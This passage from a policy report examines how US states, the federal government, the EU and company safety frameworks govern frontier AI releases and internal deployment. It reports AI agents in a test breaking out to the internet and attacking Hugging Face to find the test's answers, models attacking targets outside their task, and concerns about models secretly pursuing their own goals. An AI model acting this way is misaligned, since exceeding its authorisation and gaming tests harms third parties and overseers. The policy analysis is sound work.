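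According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law doesn't specify the standards or methods, but a company must follow its framework once it has published it. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must also publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety assessments of each new or substantially modified model before deploying it. Models that were already available when the law took effect need a report only if the developer substantially modifies them.

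California does not require government approval before release, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes. The state's main check comes after something has gone wrong. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

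This penalty looks low under the earlier formula for deterring thin REACH dossiers. Suppose a company promised a test that costs $565,000, roughly the estimated participants' pay in the novice biology trial, and then skipped it. If the penalty was $1 million and the company still had to run the test when caught, it could expect to save money by skipping the test unless the chance of detection exceeded 36 per cent. The incentive to comply is probably stronger than this, because bad publicity adds to the cost and a company could commit several violations at once. Companies also decide what to promise.

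The approach is known as "trust but verify", after a recommendation in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy because AI changes so fast, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later rules can use. The group adds that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which is the verification part of the approach.

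In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version enacted that December takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the enacted law's requirements as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, much like California's, and does not mention a ban on releases.

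In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent audits of large developers. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. They are too infrequent to cover each model from a company such as Anthropic, which releases a flagship every 74 days and would release about five between audits. They are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures. OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws.

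### Federal accords and bills

As of late 2026, the federal government had no binding rules on releasing AI models. President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release testing in mid-2026, after cancelling an earlier signing because he thought the order was too burdensome. The order set up a voluntary testing system, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Zvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that the policy analyst Dean Ball and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this system was probably worse than nothing.

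On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, and the government can do little if a company breaks it. It may still change behaviour, because six direct competitors made the same public promise.

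Congress has considered stronger measures. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe two bills from July. The bipartisan Frontier Act would require independent evaluations and incident reports, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, reports that none of these proposals had become law by late November.

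Overriding state laws would be a serious loss if the federal replacement were weak or late. TSCA pre-emption at least lapses when EPA misses an evaluation deadline.

### What company frameworks commit developers to

State laws mostly hold developers to their own policies, so the content of those policies matters a great deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares a dozen of them. Most companies name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, and describe the safeguards they would need at each level and when they would halt a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the developers of the leading open-weight models.

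How much a framework requires depends on what triggers a new assessment. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements from further training and better methods of drawing out the model's abilities. At Anthropic's pace of release, the six-month test alone would have required a comprehensive assessment of only about every third release. A company that releases models faster can therefore end up fully assessing a smaller share of them, even if it follows its policy.

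Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The old version committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, according to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published risk reports and safety plans.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the public may end up using models from less careful developers. But a lead on Epoch's index typically lasts about seven weeks, so a condition that requires a significant lead may seldom be met. The change also exposed a weakness in laws based on company frameworks. SB 53, which was already in force, lets a company withdraw a safety commitment as long as it publishes the new text and a justification.

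### Two OpenAI releases that waited

Later in 2026 OpenAI held back models on safety grounds. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls.

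On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later the company began giving a limited group of organisations access to the model, with ordinary subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

A staged release reduces harm from a missed danger and gives assessors more time, much as EPA's orders let a new chemical onto the market under conditions. But this rollout began before the public had the evidence. On 28 September, 25 days after it began, The Next Web reported the UK AI Security Institute's results on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for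 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have seen these results before release.

The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI made both decisions itself, and they show that a developer will sometimes delay a valuable product because of its own test results. They are weaker evidence that developers will do so routinely, because OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its agents attacked another company during a test that summer. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a postponed release than about one that went ahead because the company interpreted doubtful results generously.

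### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, they were looking for the test's answers. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

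The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Several legal experts therefore thought it did not apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying the Commission would apply the rules during testing only if a model got out and affected the EU market. On this reading, the Act would apply during testing only after containment had failed, too late for pre-release testing to help.

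Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote about this gap before the incidents, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them. A company may use such a system to write code or train its successor, so a model that secretly pursued its own goals could influence later models. The public would also have no independent way to judge the danger.

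Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in other industries, focusing on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, where harm can also spread quickly and irreversibly. Regulators in these fields generally require some risk evaluation, disclosure of safety information to selected people, and limits on access within the organisation.

Under TSCA's research exemption, a company can make a new chemical without filing a premanufacture notice if it makes only small quantities, no more than it reasonably needs for research and development. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must tell those who handle the substance about any health risk it has reason to suspect. The exemption makes sense because a few grams in a laboratory expose few people, and EPA reviews the chemical before the company starts selling it.

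The quantity limit has no obvious counterpart for AI. A single model can run as thousands of copies, and a developer may use it throughout the company for months before release. Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. A closer equivalent would limit what a model can do and connect to. Stix and colleagues recommend tests for deception before internal use, rules on who may use a system and for what, an internal oversight board, and disclosure to selected government agencies.

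Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover extensive internal use of its models. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. As under TSCA's research exemption, the company assesses the risk and decides whether to proceed, but California at least learns that the use is happening.

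### Should a government have to approve each model?

Supporters of mandatory approval often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews a company's trials before deciding whether its drug can go on sale. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examine this model in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, which defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them.

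Carpenter and Ezell found that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly in several ways if regulators apply it simplistically. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and others build on it. The harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities, and they may spread beyond the AI model's users. Responsibility is divided among many companies. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving tests.

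In its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traced much of the FDA's power to its control over market entry, which gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. Doctors know a great deal about drugs partly because drug makers can't sell them without trials. The National Research Council's finding that data on drugs were much fuller than data on TSCA chemicals supports this point about incentives.

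In their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but warn that demanding too much of it before acting leads regulators to neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper proposes starting with rules that produce evidence and lists 15 goals for them. Such rules would avoid the Catch-22 that EPA faced under the old section 4.

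Their argument supports reporting, audits and access for testers more directly than it supports approval. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of AEI, a conservative think tank, also favours mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly because SB 53 leaves room for experiments. Both sides can therefore agree on collecting evidence, but they disagree about whether a model should be available while officials examine it.

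Opponents of requiring approval warn that it would create a queue, as EPA's review of new chemicals did, but the number of models alone doesn't make one inevitable. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or about 57 new ones a year. EPA received nearly three times that many premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2025. If a review took one team 20 business days, the team could finish about 12 a year, so five teams could just about keep up.

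The estimate is optimistic in other ways. Five teams would be busy more than 90% of the time, so a few simultaneous releases would cause delays. The estimate leaves out substantially modified models, disputes with developers and the shortage of experienced testers. The EPA also had a 90-day limit and usually exceeded it. A delay of a few months would matter little for an industrial solvent but could outlast the commercial life of a leading AI model.

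The claim that approval favours large firms is partly right. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 1 per cent of annual revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01 per cent from one earning $50 billion. But any firm training a model above the threshold already pays for an enormous amount of computing, so the review probably wouldn't be what kept a small firm out. The greater risk is that established firms could keep selling their existing models while a newcomer's waited for review. Manufacturers of new chemicals complained to GAO about the same problem. Setting a review deadline for existing models too, as the EU has done for its own rules, would limit that advantage.

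The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models. A developer that discovers a danger in a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it, as the EU's Code requires, but it can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A wrongly delayed model can still be released later, so wrongly releasing one is a much worse mistake. An approval rule limited to the release of weights would also cover fewer products, although developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction could ignore it.

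Some proposals fall between disclosure and approval. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed that the federal government accredit private organisations to work inside AI companies, check their safety practices and call in regulators when the companies fall short. This would add reviewers without waiting for a government agency to hire them, but the organisations would need to be independent of the companies they inspected. The Senate draft would let the government block a model. Companies could release models without approval unless the government stepped in, so officials would have to find the danger in time, as EPA must with existing chemicals.
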